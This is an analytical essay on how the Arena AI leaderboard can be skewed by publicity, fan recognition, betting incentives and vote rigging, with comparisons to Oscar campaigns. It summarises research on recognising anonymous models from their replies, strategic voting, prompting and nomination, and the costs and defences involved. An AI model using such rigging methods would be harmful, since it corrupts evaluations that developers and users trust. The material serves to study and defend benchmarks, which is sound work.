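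### Code-named previews

In 2024 a chatbot named im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot appeared on Arena and briefly reached first place. OpenAI then revealed that it was GPT-4o. *Kimi K3.1藏不住了* (roughly, "Kimi K3.1 can't hide any longer"), a 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, calls anonymous entries almost an old tradition among AI companies.

The biggest preview so far was of a Google image model code-named Nano Banana, which went onto LMArena in early August 2025. According to Google's *How Nano Banana got its name*, product manager Naina Raisinghani created the code name by joining two of her own nicknames. People were soon sharing pictures the model had edited. On 26 August it joined the leaderboards under both its code name and its official name, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

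LMArena's *What is Nano Banana?* credits Nano Banana with drawing more than five million votes to the site, including over 2.5 million for the model itself. The model also had the largest lead in the site's history, 171 points. The post also invited readers to try the model, so the leaderboard was promoting the launch too.

Publicity alone could hardly have produced that lead, which corresponds to winning 73% of battles. If the model had been no better than the runner-up, about 46% of voters would have had to recognise it and choose it regardless of what it drew. More likely, people came because the pictures were good. Excitement may have added some points, but the totals don't show how many.

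The newcomers also asked for pictures in parts of the site where the models could only write. On 2 September 2025, Arena began using an AI model to find these requests and exclude them from the ranking of models that interpret images, and on 8 September it began excluding them from the text ranking too. Someone who asks for a picture and gets two written replies has little reason to prefer either, so those votes would mostly have added noise.

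A more recent preview began on 22 October 2026, when a model named Kibitz appeared on Arena. Users suspected that it was Kimi K3.1, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which had tested earlier models under the names Kiwido, Kiwire and Kivine. They posted its 3D scenes and compared them with its rivals' work. Opinions were mixed. One tester found that Kibitz built a courtyard garden in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took, but thought Astra's garden was just as attractive. Another tester preferred Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

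The next morning Moonshot released a 24-second video that showed the name Kimi K3.1 on a computer screen. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out that day, and Arena added it to its web-development leaderboard. The timing fits the users' guess, though Moonshot had not confirmed it when 字母榜 published its article.

字母榜 estimated that a preview provides more than half of a model's publicity before the developer says the model is its own. A preview can also backfire, because the results that spread online tend to be the most impressive ones, and the released model may disappoint people who expected all its work to look like that.

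There were also allegations of a paid influencer campaign for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the social network X. Franzen (2026) mentioned them in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* but gave no details. Paid posts would affect the ranking only if they changed who voted, what voters asked or which replies voters recognised.

Arena's rules require some publicity. To get a score for a model available only on Arena, a developer must make a public commitment, which can be a blog post or a post on X. Arena also requires the model to be available in Direct Chat, where visitors pick a model by name, so the announcement sends the developer's followers to the site that collects the votes.

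### What blind voting removes

Publicity often works by making something look popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, measured this effect with a website called Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for American teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by little-known bands. Participants picked a song from a list, listened to it, rated it and could then download it.

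The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In each run, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers split the others at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they could also see how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. The first run listed the songs in random order, and the second put the most downloaded at the top.

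Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, reported how people in these worlds behaved:

| Measure | Random order | Sorted by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a mid-ranked song | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality of downloads (Gini coefficient) | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

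The Gini coefficient is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when a single song has them all. The coefficient was only 0.19 among people in the second run who saw no download counts.

Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by the choices of people who saw no counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed 12,207 participants a reversed order of popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

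*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that popularity influenced which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Arena voters don't choose which models to try, because the site picks both, however famous either one is.

Arena also hides the models' ranks until after the vote. A visible score can influence votes directly. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues with more than 100,000 comments on a site similar to Reddit. Comments given one artificial up-vote by the researchers were more likely to receive further up-votes.

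The result of a blind vote still depends on who votes. Salganik and Watts ran Music Lab a third time with 2,930 people who were older and more international than earlier participants. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds in the second run, but came fifth and sixth in the third run's two worlds. The songs' average ranks correlated at 0.93 between the first two runs, which had similar participants, but at only 0.52 between the second and third.

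### New voters and new questions

Newcomers to Arena help a model if their tastes or questions suit it. Their number alone doesn't help, since Arena gives their questions to the model's rivals too. Moonshot's video, for example, showed Kimi K3.1 writing code for a complex 3D scene, which could encourage viewers to ask for 3D scenes on Arena.

Suppose a model wins 65% of battles about 3D scenes and 50% of all others. If 3D scenes make up 5% of the prompts, it wins 50.75% of its battles overall. If publicity raises their share to 20%, it wins 53% and gains about 16 rating points, even though no voter has recognised it and its replies are no better. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can also shift the mix of prompts deliberately, by writing them in a language that favours a particular model.

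When Arena introduced the "preliminary" label in September 2025, three weeks after Nano Banana's release, it said scores could shift as prompts and votes changed. In May 2026, two weeks after first listing OpenAI's gpt-image-2, it updated the model's score to reflect what Arena called its "full user base". The first score presumably came from a narrower group of users. Arena's changelog does not give the size of the change.

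### When fans recognise a model

Fans can have a larger effect if they know which reply is their favourite's. Suppose a share *f* of the voters in a model's battles recognise it and always choose it, while everyone else chooses it with probability *w*. Its overall win rate is:

f + (1 − f)w

If *f* is 5% and *w* is 50%, the win rate becomes 52.5%, which is worth about 17 rating points. Other shares give:

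| Voters who recognise the model and always choose it | Win rate | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 3 |
| 2% | 51% | 7 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 |

A gain of 17 points can move a model up many places. In Arena's text ranking for 12 to 18 October 2026, Kimi K3 was 16th with 1488 points, and 17 more would have put it third (杨, 2026, *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*). The same gain would have left Claude Opus 5.5 in second place, one point behind the leader.

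The published confidence interval would not show this bias. With 10,000 votes, a 17-point gain from fans would be well outside the margin of error, so it would look like a real difference in quality. If the share of fans among voters stayed the same, more votes would narrow the interval but would not remove the bias.

In practice the gain would probably be smaller. Fame attracts critics as well as fans. If 3% of voters always chose the model and 2% always rejected it, the gain would fall from 17 points to about three. Interest also fades after a launch, so later votes would dilute the gain, as they dilute a lucky score from private testing. And some fans would have preferred the model's replies even without knowing whose they were, so their loyalty doesn't raise its score.

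A visitor who judges enough battles can learn to recognise a model by its habits, because the models' names appear after each vote. Popular test prompts may also help. Developers like to ask new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and Kibitz answered with an interactive page that let users change the bird's pedalling speed. Someone who had seen that page online might recognise a similar one in a battle.

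Arena has found a related effect among people who had already chosen a model. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of Direct Chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, and in May it began counting the votes. Models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to its rating formula to remove that advantage. These users may have liked the company's style, or its models may have continued the conversation more smoothly. Either way, people who come to the site for a particular company's model can't be treated as a neutral sample of voters.

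### Bets on the ranking

Bettors, like developers, can profit from a high rank, because the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi take bets on which company or model will lead Arena's text ranking on a given date. Polymarket's monthly contracts drew $36.3 million in trading in December 2025 and $4.2 million in October 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), an article on a site that also advertises prediction markets. The monthly totals from August 2025 to October 2026 add up to about $202 million. Much of that may be the same money changing hands repeatedly, so the amount at stake is smaller.

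The contracts for December 2026 use the ranking with style control off, so a model can still gain from the length and formatting of its answers. Kalshi will check the ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December and Polymarket at noon. Polymarket breaks ties between companies by their unrounded scores, then by alphabetical order.

Small differences could decide some of these bets. On 24 November, Google had the top three models, with scores of 1539, 1528 and 1523. A Kalshi contract is a bet on a single model, and only 11 points separated the first two. Assuming the gap is similar without style control, the second model could close it if about 3% of the voters in its battles recognised it and always chose it. Polymarket's contract covers all of a company's models, so an outsider would have to lift a rival past all three. Polymarket also attracts far more money than Kalshi, whose October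 contracts drew only about $97,000.

Stanford researchers have studied a similar weakness in bets on the price of bitcoin. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) explains that traders can buy or sell the asset whose price settles their bet, which people betting on elections or sport cannot do. Arena bettors can likewise vote on the site that settles their bets, although they must wait for the right model to appear. Arena's agreements with developers don't bind these bettors.

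There is no documented case of bettors campaigning for a model on Arena or organising votes for it. The markets give them a motive, but trading volumes don't show that anyone has acted on it.

### Measuring the effect

Nobody has published a measurement of how much publicity changes a model's rating. Comparing scores before and after a launch would not isolate the effect of publicity, because stronger rivals may arrive in the same week and the developer may have changed the model.

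A better test would follow an unchanged model through its announcement and compare the votes of regular voters with those of people who first came to the site afterwards. Arena would need the date of each vote, an anonymous code for each voter and, ideally, the link that brought the voter to the site. Researchers could compare the two groups on similar prompts to separate a change in questions from a change in voters. They would also need to track other models over the same period, in case the newcomers vote differently on all models.

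Arena could find out how often people recognise a model by asking a random sample of voters to guess which model wrote each reply, just after they vote and before the names appear. If the model won much more often among voters who guessed correctly, recognition might be influencing votes, though people who know a model well may also have good reasons to like it. Researchers could test whether recognition was the cause by having another model rewrite some replies in a neutral style, with the content unchanged, and checking whether those voters' preference weakened.

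The basic comparison between newcomers and regulars would need about 6,300 votes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.5 percentage points. Nano Banana collected hundreds of times as many votes, so Arena may already have enough data to estimate the effect for at least that launch.

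## Coordinated and dishonest voting

Fans who recognise a favourite model may vote for it out of enthusiasm. In vote rigging, a developer, bettor or group of supporters seeks out one model's battles and votes for it regardless of what it writes, by hand, through hired voters or with a script. This is easy in an ordinary online poll, where voters can see the names. Arena hides the names and chooses the two models itself, so a rigger who can't tell the replies apart can only guess, which favours no particular model. The protection fails if the rigger can recognise a model from its answers.

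### Recognising an anonymous model

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple programs to judge from a reply's wording whether a particular model had written it. With well-chosen prompts, the programs were right more than 95% of the time for most of the 22 models tested. The researchers reported the weakness to Arena in August 2024, and Arena's founders Angelopoulos, Chiang and Stoica co-wrote the paper.

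The test used equal numbers of replies from the target model and from other models, which makes the task look easier than it would be in practice. On a leaderboard of 129 models, the target writes about eight replies in every 1,000. A program with a 5% error rate would catch seven or eight of them and wrongly pick out about 50 others. A rigger relying on it would give many votes to other models, but those votes would be spread across many models, while the correct ones would all help the target.

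Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tried the harder task of identifying which of 25 models had written a reply. Their program was right about 79% of the time. When they collected replies from three models through Arena itself, the program identified between 22 and 30 of every 30. Fleisig and colleagues used cruder methods and had less success. When a quarter of the replies came from the target model, their guesses were right more than 80% of the time for most open-weight models but only 40% to 50% of the time for OpenAI's.

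All these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. Either way, developers have an advantage over outsiders because they know how their own models write.

### How many votes it takes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues then simulated rigging on a copy of about 1.7 million Arena votes. The simulated rigger identified the target model with 95% accuracy, voted for it whenever it seemed to appear, and skipped the other battles.

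| Starting place | Place reached | Votes cast for the model | Battles entered to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th | 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th | 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th | 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

These vote counts are plausible. If a model has 10,000 honest votes and wins half its battles, 526 extra votes for it raise its rating by about 17 points. A newly listed model with Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes would need only 53 for the same gain.

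The larger obstacle is getting a battle that includes the target model. With 129 models equally likely to appear, each takes part in about 1.6% of battles, so the rigger must enter about 65 battles to cast one useful vote. A website can notice someone entering that many battles for each of a few hundred votes more easily than it can notice the few hundred votes alone.

New models are easier to find because Arena has tended to show them more often. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, sent 100 prompts to Arena in October 2024. A fifth of the replies came from the Yi-Lightning family of models, which was released two days later. Although Singh and colleagues did not study rigging, they pointed out that Arena tells developers when a private test begins and which code name their model has, so a dishonest developer would know when to vote and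 what to look for.

### Why votes on other models count

Min and colleagues found that a rigger can also make use of battles in which the target model doesn't appear. For example, suppose models A, B and C each meet the other two in 100 battles, and a rigger who wants A to win controls four of the votes between B and C.

| | Honest votes | Rigger gives four of B's votes to C |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50–50 | 50–50 |
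| A against C | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| B against C | 62–38 | 58–42 |
| Total wins for A | 110 | 110 |
| Total wins for B | 112 | 108 |
| Total wins for C | 78 | 82 |

When every pair of competitors meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks them by total wins. B leads A by about five rating points in the honest count and trails by about five after the rigging, although nobody changed a vote about A.

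In simulations with 20,000 rigged votes, voting only in battles that included the target model raised it by an average of four places, while voting in every battle raised it by about ten. Even when the target never appeared in a battle, the second method raised it by five or six places. According to Min and colleagues, a few hundred rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank.

That simulation assumed the rigger always knew which models were answering. The gain fell to between four and six places when the names stayed hidden in half the models' battles. In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, a rigger using Min and colleagues' identification program gained an average of five places with access to past votes and three with only the public ratings. The targets were small models well below first place, so these results are weak evidence of how easily someone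 could rig the top of the leaderboard.

### The link to the Borda count

In an election method called the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. The candidate with the most points wins. Political scientists have long known that this lets supporters of A hurt B, their main rival, by insincerely ranking B below candidates they care nothing about.

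Arena's voters never rank all the models, but the Bradley-Terry model combines their separate choices much as a Borda count combines full rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose work Fleisig and colleagues built on, showed that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the choices of people with different tastes implicitly ranks the options by their Borda count. A model's place therefore depends on its average chance of beating each of the other models, so a change anywhere in the field can affect it.

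New entries can also change the order of existing ones. Suppose a leaderboard has only two models, and B beats A by 51 votes to 49. A third model, C, is then added and loses to A by 60 to 40 but to B by only 52 to 48. A now has 109 wins and B has 103, so A takes first place even though voters still slightly prefer B to A.

This works because C is a tougher opponent for B than for A. If a single number described each model's strength, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, B would also do slightly better than A against C. But models are better at some things than others, and a developer can exploit that with a well-chosen entry.

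### Three ways to exploit it

Fleisig and colleagues tested three strategies for promoting a target model on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. In strategic voting, the rigger identifies the models in each battle and casts whichever vote most helps the target. In strategic prompting, the rigger votes honestly but asks questions the target handles unusually well, such as questions in a particular language. In strategic nomination, the rigger enters copies of another model that tends to take wins from the target's rivals. This differs from entering copies of one's own model in the hope that one scores well by chance.

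| Strategy | Limit in the test | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting, with ratings recalculated for every vote | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Strategic voting, by a quick rule of thumb | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | 10,000 battles | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | 10 copies of one model | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both limits | 45 places |

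Strategic voting had the broadest effect, moving 23 of the 55 models up by more than ten places. Prompting in Hungarian lifted one model 15 places, from 33rd to 18th. When Fleisig and colleagues sorted prompts by features such as creativity or mathematics instead of language, the largest gain was 14 places. Such prompts would be harder to spot than a sudden increase in Hungarian prompts.

Models gained most when many rivals scored just above them. Nomination typically raised a model by one to seven places, and only nine models rose more than ten places when Fleisig and colleagues combined it with prompting.

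The researchers probably overestimated some of the gains from prompting and nomination because of how they simulated new battles. For prompting, they took the language in which the target model had done best, among those with at least 20 battles, and copied those results up to 10,000 times. If a model had been lucky in 20 Hungarian battles, the simulation repeated that luck in thousands more. Gains were larger for models with fewer battles in their best language, which is consistent with luck, although models may also differ more in languages that few people use.

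The nomination test has a similar problem. Fleisig and colleagues tried copying each of the other models, kept the one whose copies helped most, and reused its recorded results. Ten copies of a typical model in this data would add about 36,000 battles, more than a third of the original total. A real leaderboard would have to collect those votes from visitors, and the copies' results would vary by chance.

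Arena accepts models only from their original developers, which makes nomination even harder. A company would have to build its own models with the right pattern of strengths and weaknesses, rather than enter ten copies of a competitor's model, and that is a lot of work to gain a few places on the leaderboard.

### Does a bigger leaderboard help?

The number of votes needed to rig a leaderboard rises only in proportion to the leaderboard's size. Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of their data from a quarter of the original to double, and rigging 10% of the votes gave about the same gain each time. The gains for prompting and nomination rose slightly with size.

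Fleisig and colleagues found that, in the original data, many models could rise two or three places if a rigger controlled less than 2% of the votes, or 2,000. Arena's text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so the same share would be about 100,000. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that a few hundred votes can be enough, but they counted only votes in the target model's own battles. Their rigger entered 45,000 battles to reach first place, or 2.6% of the records they used, which is close to Fleisig and colleagues' 2%.

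The leaderboard's vote total also protects a new model less than an old one. A model added last week may have only a few thousand votes, even if the leaderboard has collected millions on others.

### When a handful of votes decides first place

The order at the top can be fragile even if nobody cheats. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Checking every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings in full. The recalculation confirmed every reversal they report, but they may have missed smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader.

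| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those votes, the second-placed version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because, in the Bradley-Terry model, a vote pulls on a rating in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a win (counted as 1) pulls its rating up by 0.1 units, while a loss (counted as 0) pulls it down by 0.9.

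The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the two versions of GPT-4 were almost level and the researchers deliberately searched for the most damaging votes to remove. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. Basketball results were nearly as fragile, and that isn't evidence that the games were rigged. A lead this small is best treated as no evidence that either model is better.

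Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was sturdier because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, since MT-bench was also fairly sturdy when an AI model did the judging: 40 of 2,400 votes had to be removed to change the ranking. MT-bench covered only six models, so wide gaps in their performance may have mattered as much as the questions. The researchers recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that don't separate good models from bad, and sending specialist questions to people who can judge the answers.

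Careless votes can also shift rankings. Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of about 55,000 Arena votes with random ones and tracked the rankings of three models. One rose five places, one fell five, and the third did not move. When they instead changed the same share of votes to favor a chosen model, the three rose four, nine and seven places. The second test assumes a lot of cheating, because the three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles.

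Random votes favour no particular model. If 10% of voters choose at random, a model that would have won 60% of its battles wins 59%, and its lead over its opponents shrinks from 70 rating points to 63. Rankings change mainly because there are fewer informative votes to separate closely ranked models.

Careless votes are also hard to remove. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and no time limit. The students often agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance. A leaderboard that discarded unusual votes would therefore lose many honest opinions. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since people tend to agree more about models than about individual answers.

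### Checking the voters

Arena already had bot detection, limits on voting and a check for suspicious users when Huang, Nasr and colleagues began working with it. In January 2025 it was adding a login and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from automated programs. These measures are meant to make rigging expensive, since no check can stop a rich attacker from hiring real people. Huang, Nasr and colleagues write the cost as:

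cost = (N/m) × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of identifying the model

N is the number of battles or votes the rigger needs, m is the number each account can make before the site blocks it, and N/m is rounded up to a whole number. Requiring a login raises the price of an account, and a tighter limit on voting lowers m, so the rigger needs more accounts. If the site has no defences, the researchers estimate a total cost of about $440, nearly all of it for building the identification program.

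By one estimate, refusing to count repeated prompts would add about $2.20 to the cost of each action, because the rigger would have to prepare for each new prompt. At that price, the 45,000 battles needed to move from second place to first would cost about $99,000. That would deter most hobbyists but not a large AI company, and a developer that could recognise its own model more cheaply would pay less.

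Leaderboard operators can also look for unusual voting records. Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculated how likely an ordinary voter would be to make each person's choices, and flagged records more unusual than 99% of simulated honest ones. This caught riggers who voted at random when their target model wasn't in the comparison, but not those who imitated ordinary voters. Publishing slightly altered ratings helped catch the imitators, because their votes followed the altered ratings, but it also made the public leaderboard less accurate.

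Min and colleagues measured two simpler defences. The first suspended people who gave the same response many times in a row. Even with a limit of 100 repeats, it removed 80% of the gain from riggers who always abstained when the target was absent, but it would do nothing against riggers who varied their responses. The second discarded any vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning, based on its past record. With this filter, the two most effective strategies they tested gained six or seven places instead of nine or ten. The filter would also discard every honest upset between models at least 147 points apart, making strong models look more dominant than they are.

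### Changing the calculation

Vote checks can't stop strategic nomination, because the voters are honest. Fleisig and colleagues propose changing how the leaderboard counts wins. Their proposal is based on a variant of the Borda count that gives a candidate one point for first place on a ballot, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The Pacific nation of Nauru elects its parliament this way, while neighbouring Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count in some elections. Researchers have documented strategic voting and nomination in both countries, but these tactics seem much less effective in Nauru.

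To adapt this for a leaderboard, Fleisig and colleagues first rank the models by their head-to-head records. They then give each model's wins a weight that depends on its place, r:

weight = (1 − β) + β/r

β controls how strong the change is. At zero, every win counts equally, as it does now. At 0.75, a win by the first-placed model has a weight of 1, and a win by the tenth-placed model has a weight of 0.325. The researchers then measured the most each model could gain from strategic nomination.

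| β | Largest gain, in places | Average gain, in places | Agreement with the usual ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a setting of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. It also changes the honest ranking. The last column shows Kendall's tau, which would be 1 if the order stayed the same. A value of 0.946 means that about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models swap order. A setting of 0.5 looks at least as good, since it lowers both the average and the largest gain and reverses only about 19 pairs. Fleisig and colleagues tested the weights only against nomination, not against strategic voting or prompting.

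To counter strategic prompting, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups, for example by language, and giving every group the same weight. Submitting many Hungarian prompts would then not increase the total weight of Hungarian. But equal weights would also give each vote in a rarely used language far more influence, so a rigger could achieve more with fewer votes there. Weights based on how many people normally use each language would avoid this. They also sketch a formula in which similar prompts and replies add less and less to a rating, but they have not tested it.

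### Has anyone done it?

There is no confirmed case of a developer rigging votes on Arena. In January 2025, Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported a statement from Arena that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. Their study, and those by Min and colleagues and by Fleisig and colleagues, simulated rigging on old votes, partly to avoid corrupting the real ranking.

In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran the closest thing to a public demonstration. Their script got past Arena's bot detection and submitted votes, all ties to limit the harm. The test showed that automated votes could get in, but not that they affected the ratings, since Arena may have filtered them out afterwards. Arena announced the additional checks after the test.

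An anonymous forum user later claimed to have rigged votes on Arena and made thousands of dollars by betting on the result. The user did not claim to work for a developer. Arena replied that it could have discarded the votes without the user noticing. No public evidence confirms either account.

A music chart offers a better-documented example of fake activity around a bet. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, an article by Castle, which sells bot detection, describes a song that briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart in June 2026. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song to fourth, but Kalshi had already paid people who bet on it reaching first. Nobody has shown that the bettors bought the streams, but the case shows that a platform can catch fake activity too late to stop someone profiting from it.

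The lack of a confirmed case on Arena is only weak evidence that rigging is rare. Careful riggers would be hard to detect, particularly a group of real people who each cast a modest number of votes, like the voters who backed agreed slates in the Hugo Awards for science fiction. Outsiders also can't search for them properly, because Arena holds the account records and publishes only some of the votes. Reddit announced in July 2026 that it was cancelling nearly two million fake votes a day, but Arena does not disclose in its evaluation policy how it checks votes or how many it throws out.

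## Award campaigns and the rules written against them

Campaigns for film, song and book awards are often public, which makes them easier to study than vote rigging on Arena. At the Academy Awards, studios court a closed list of film professionals. At the Eurovision Song Contest, viewers vote by phone, text and online, and a government agency allegedly paid for adverts to win their votes. At the Hugo Awards for science fiction, anyone who buys a membership can vote.

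### What studios buy

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, has about 11,000 members. Actors nominate actors, writers nominate writers and so on, and then all members vote on the winners. Studios therefore campaign twice, first for nominations and then for final votes.

*Campaign Finance* (Press, 2025) describes some of what studios pay for. Stars and directors tour film festivals from Venice to São Paulo, partly because just over a fifth of Academy members now live outside the United States. Studios have bought the front cover of the trade magazine *Variety*, put on a Victorian-style fair with hot-air balloons, and flown a cast to New York to surprise the audience at a screening. Specialist consultants plan the campaigns.

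In about 2015 the film researcher Stephen Follows obtained the accounts of four Best Picture nominees by agreeing not to name them. He reported in *How much do Hollywood campaigns for an Oscar cost?* that 53% of the campaign money went on advertising, 12% on copies of the film for voters to watch at home, and 35% on everything else. Consultants typically earned $10,000 to $15,000 per film, with a $20,000 bonus for a Best Picture nomination and another $20,000 for a win.

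A winning campaign cost about $10 million then. Press was told that $20 million is now fairly standard for a major studio, although smaller companies spend much less. These figures are rough because studios rarely disclose their campaign budgets and sometimes count ordinary marketing in them. Neon, for example, has admitted to spending $18 million on *Anora*, three times what the film cost to make, but that sum also covered distribution.

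A small number of votes can secure an Oscar nomination. Press quotes an estimate by the awards writer Steve Pond that fewer than 1,000 first-choice votes can guarantee a Best Picture nomination, and just over 200 a nomination for best actor. The first figure is consistent with there being ten Best Picture places, because at most ten films can each have more than one-eleventh of the first-choice votes. One-eleventh would be 1,000 votes if all 11,000 members voted, and not all of them do.

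### Does the spending work?

Warner Bros. had the two favourites for Best Picture in 2026, *Sinners* and *One Battle After Another*. *Warner Bros Spent $30M on 'Sinners' and 'One Battle' Oscar Campaigns* (Ruimy, 2026) relayed a *Variety* report that the studio spent $14 million to $16 million on each. *One Battle After Another* won (Lombardo and Novey, 2026, *'One Battle After Another' takes best picture*), and a difference in spending can hardly explain that result. In 2019 Netflix's *Roma* lost to *Green Book* after a campaign that cost around $25 million, according to earlier reports cited by Fortune (2019).

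Many campaigners say money doesn't decide the winner. A publicist told Press that if anyone could buy the Best Picture award, Netflix would have won it already. Jim Fredrick, a professor who worked on the campaigns for *Million Dollar Baby* and *The Shawshank Redemption*, said in Chapman University's *For your consideration* (2015) that adverts don't sway members and mostly show support for the people who made the film. But the director of an Oscar-winning film told Press that actors who turned up to everything had helped their chances. These opinions are informed, but no one in the business can know how a film would have done without its campaign.

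Even if studios published their campaign budgets, comparing those of winners and losers wouldn't show whether spending wins prizes, because studios spend more on films that already look likely to win. The strategist Tony Angellotti told Press that the budget "necessarily expands" when a film is doing well. Winners could therefore have bigger budgets even if the spending had no effect.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because rival campaigns can cancel out. Economists use a model called the Tullock lottery for contests in which everyone pays, win or lose, and each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If two equally good films compete for a prize worth V, and their studios spend *x* and *y*, the first studio expects to gain:

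V × x/(x + y) − x

If two studios compete for an award worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total spending, a studio that spends x against its rival's y should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. This happens when V × y/(x + y)² = 1. The same holds for its rival, so each spends V/4. For a prize worth $60 million, each studio spends $15 million and wins half the time, as it would if both had spent $1. A researcher would find no connection between spending and winning, yet a studio that stopped spending while its rival continued would always lose.

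In *Close, But No Cigar* (2012), Rossman and Schilke built on this model to study films that seem made for Oscar voters. They measured the "Oscar appeal" of films from 1985 to 2009 by their similarity to recent nominees in genre, plot keywords, release date and other features. On average, Oscar appeal made no difference to profit. But films with strong Oscar appeal earned unusually high returns if they received nominations and lost heavily if they didn't.

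The study opens with two dramas from December 2005. Both were set in the rural American West and had Oscar campaigns, and each cost about $15 million. *Brokeback Mountain* received eight nominations and earned $83 million in American cinemas, while *The Three Burials of Melquiades Estrada* received none and earned $9 million. The study explains why studios would pay so much for a nomination. It doesn't show that campaigns win nominations, because it measures the kind of film a studio made, not how much the studio spent promoting it.

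Press coverage is easier to count than campaign spending. *Can media coverage predict who wins an Oscar?* counted articles about acting and directing nominees in four trade publications, from September to February of each awards season from 2010 to 2024. The most-mentioned acting nominee won five times out of 60, compared with about 12 expected if coverage had no connection with winning. Winning actors received 18.6% of the coverage in their categories and winning directors 15.3%, both less than an even share of 20%.

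That doesn't mean publicity puts voters off, because the most famous nominees got the most coverage whatever their chances, and the analysis didn't adjust for fame. It also left out everyone who campaigned but wasn't nominated, so it can't show whether coverage helps people get nominated.

Earlier prizes predict the Oscars much better. According to the statistician Iain Pardoe, whom Follows quotes, 31 of the 40 Best Picture winners from 1949 to 1988 had already won the Directors Guild of America's award. Pardoe's models could pick about 77% of Best Picture winners and 93% of winning directors. *Predicting competitions by combining conditional logistic regression and subjective Bayes* (2020) considered 47 possible predictors of Best Picture, including the guild's award and the film's other nominations.

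An early win may persuade Academy members to watch a film or to see it as a likely winner. It may also just show that directors, who vote in both contests, like the film. These models are built to forecast the winner and would work equally well in either case. To measure the early win's influence, a researcher would need cases where something other than the films' quality decided the earlier prize, such as near-ties.

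### The Riseborough nomination

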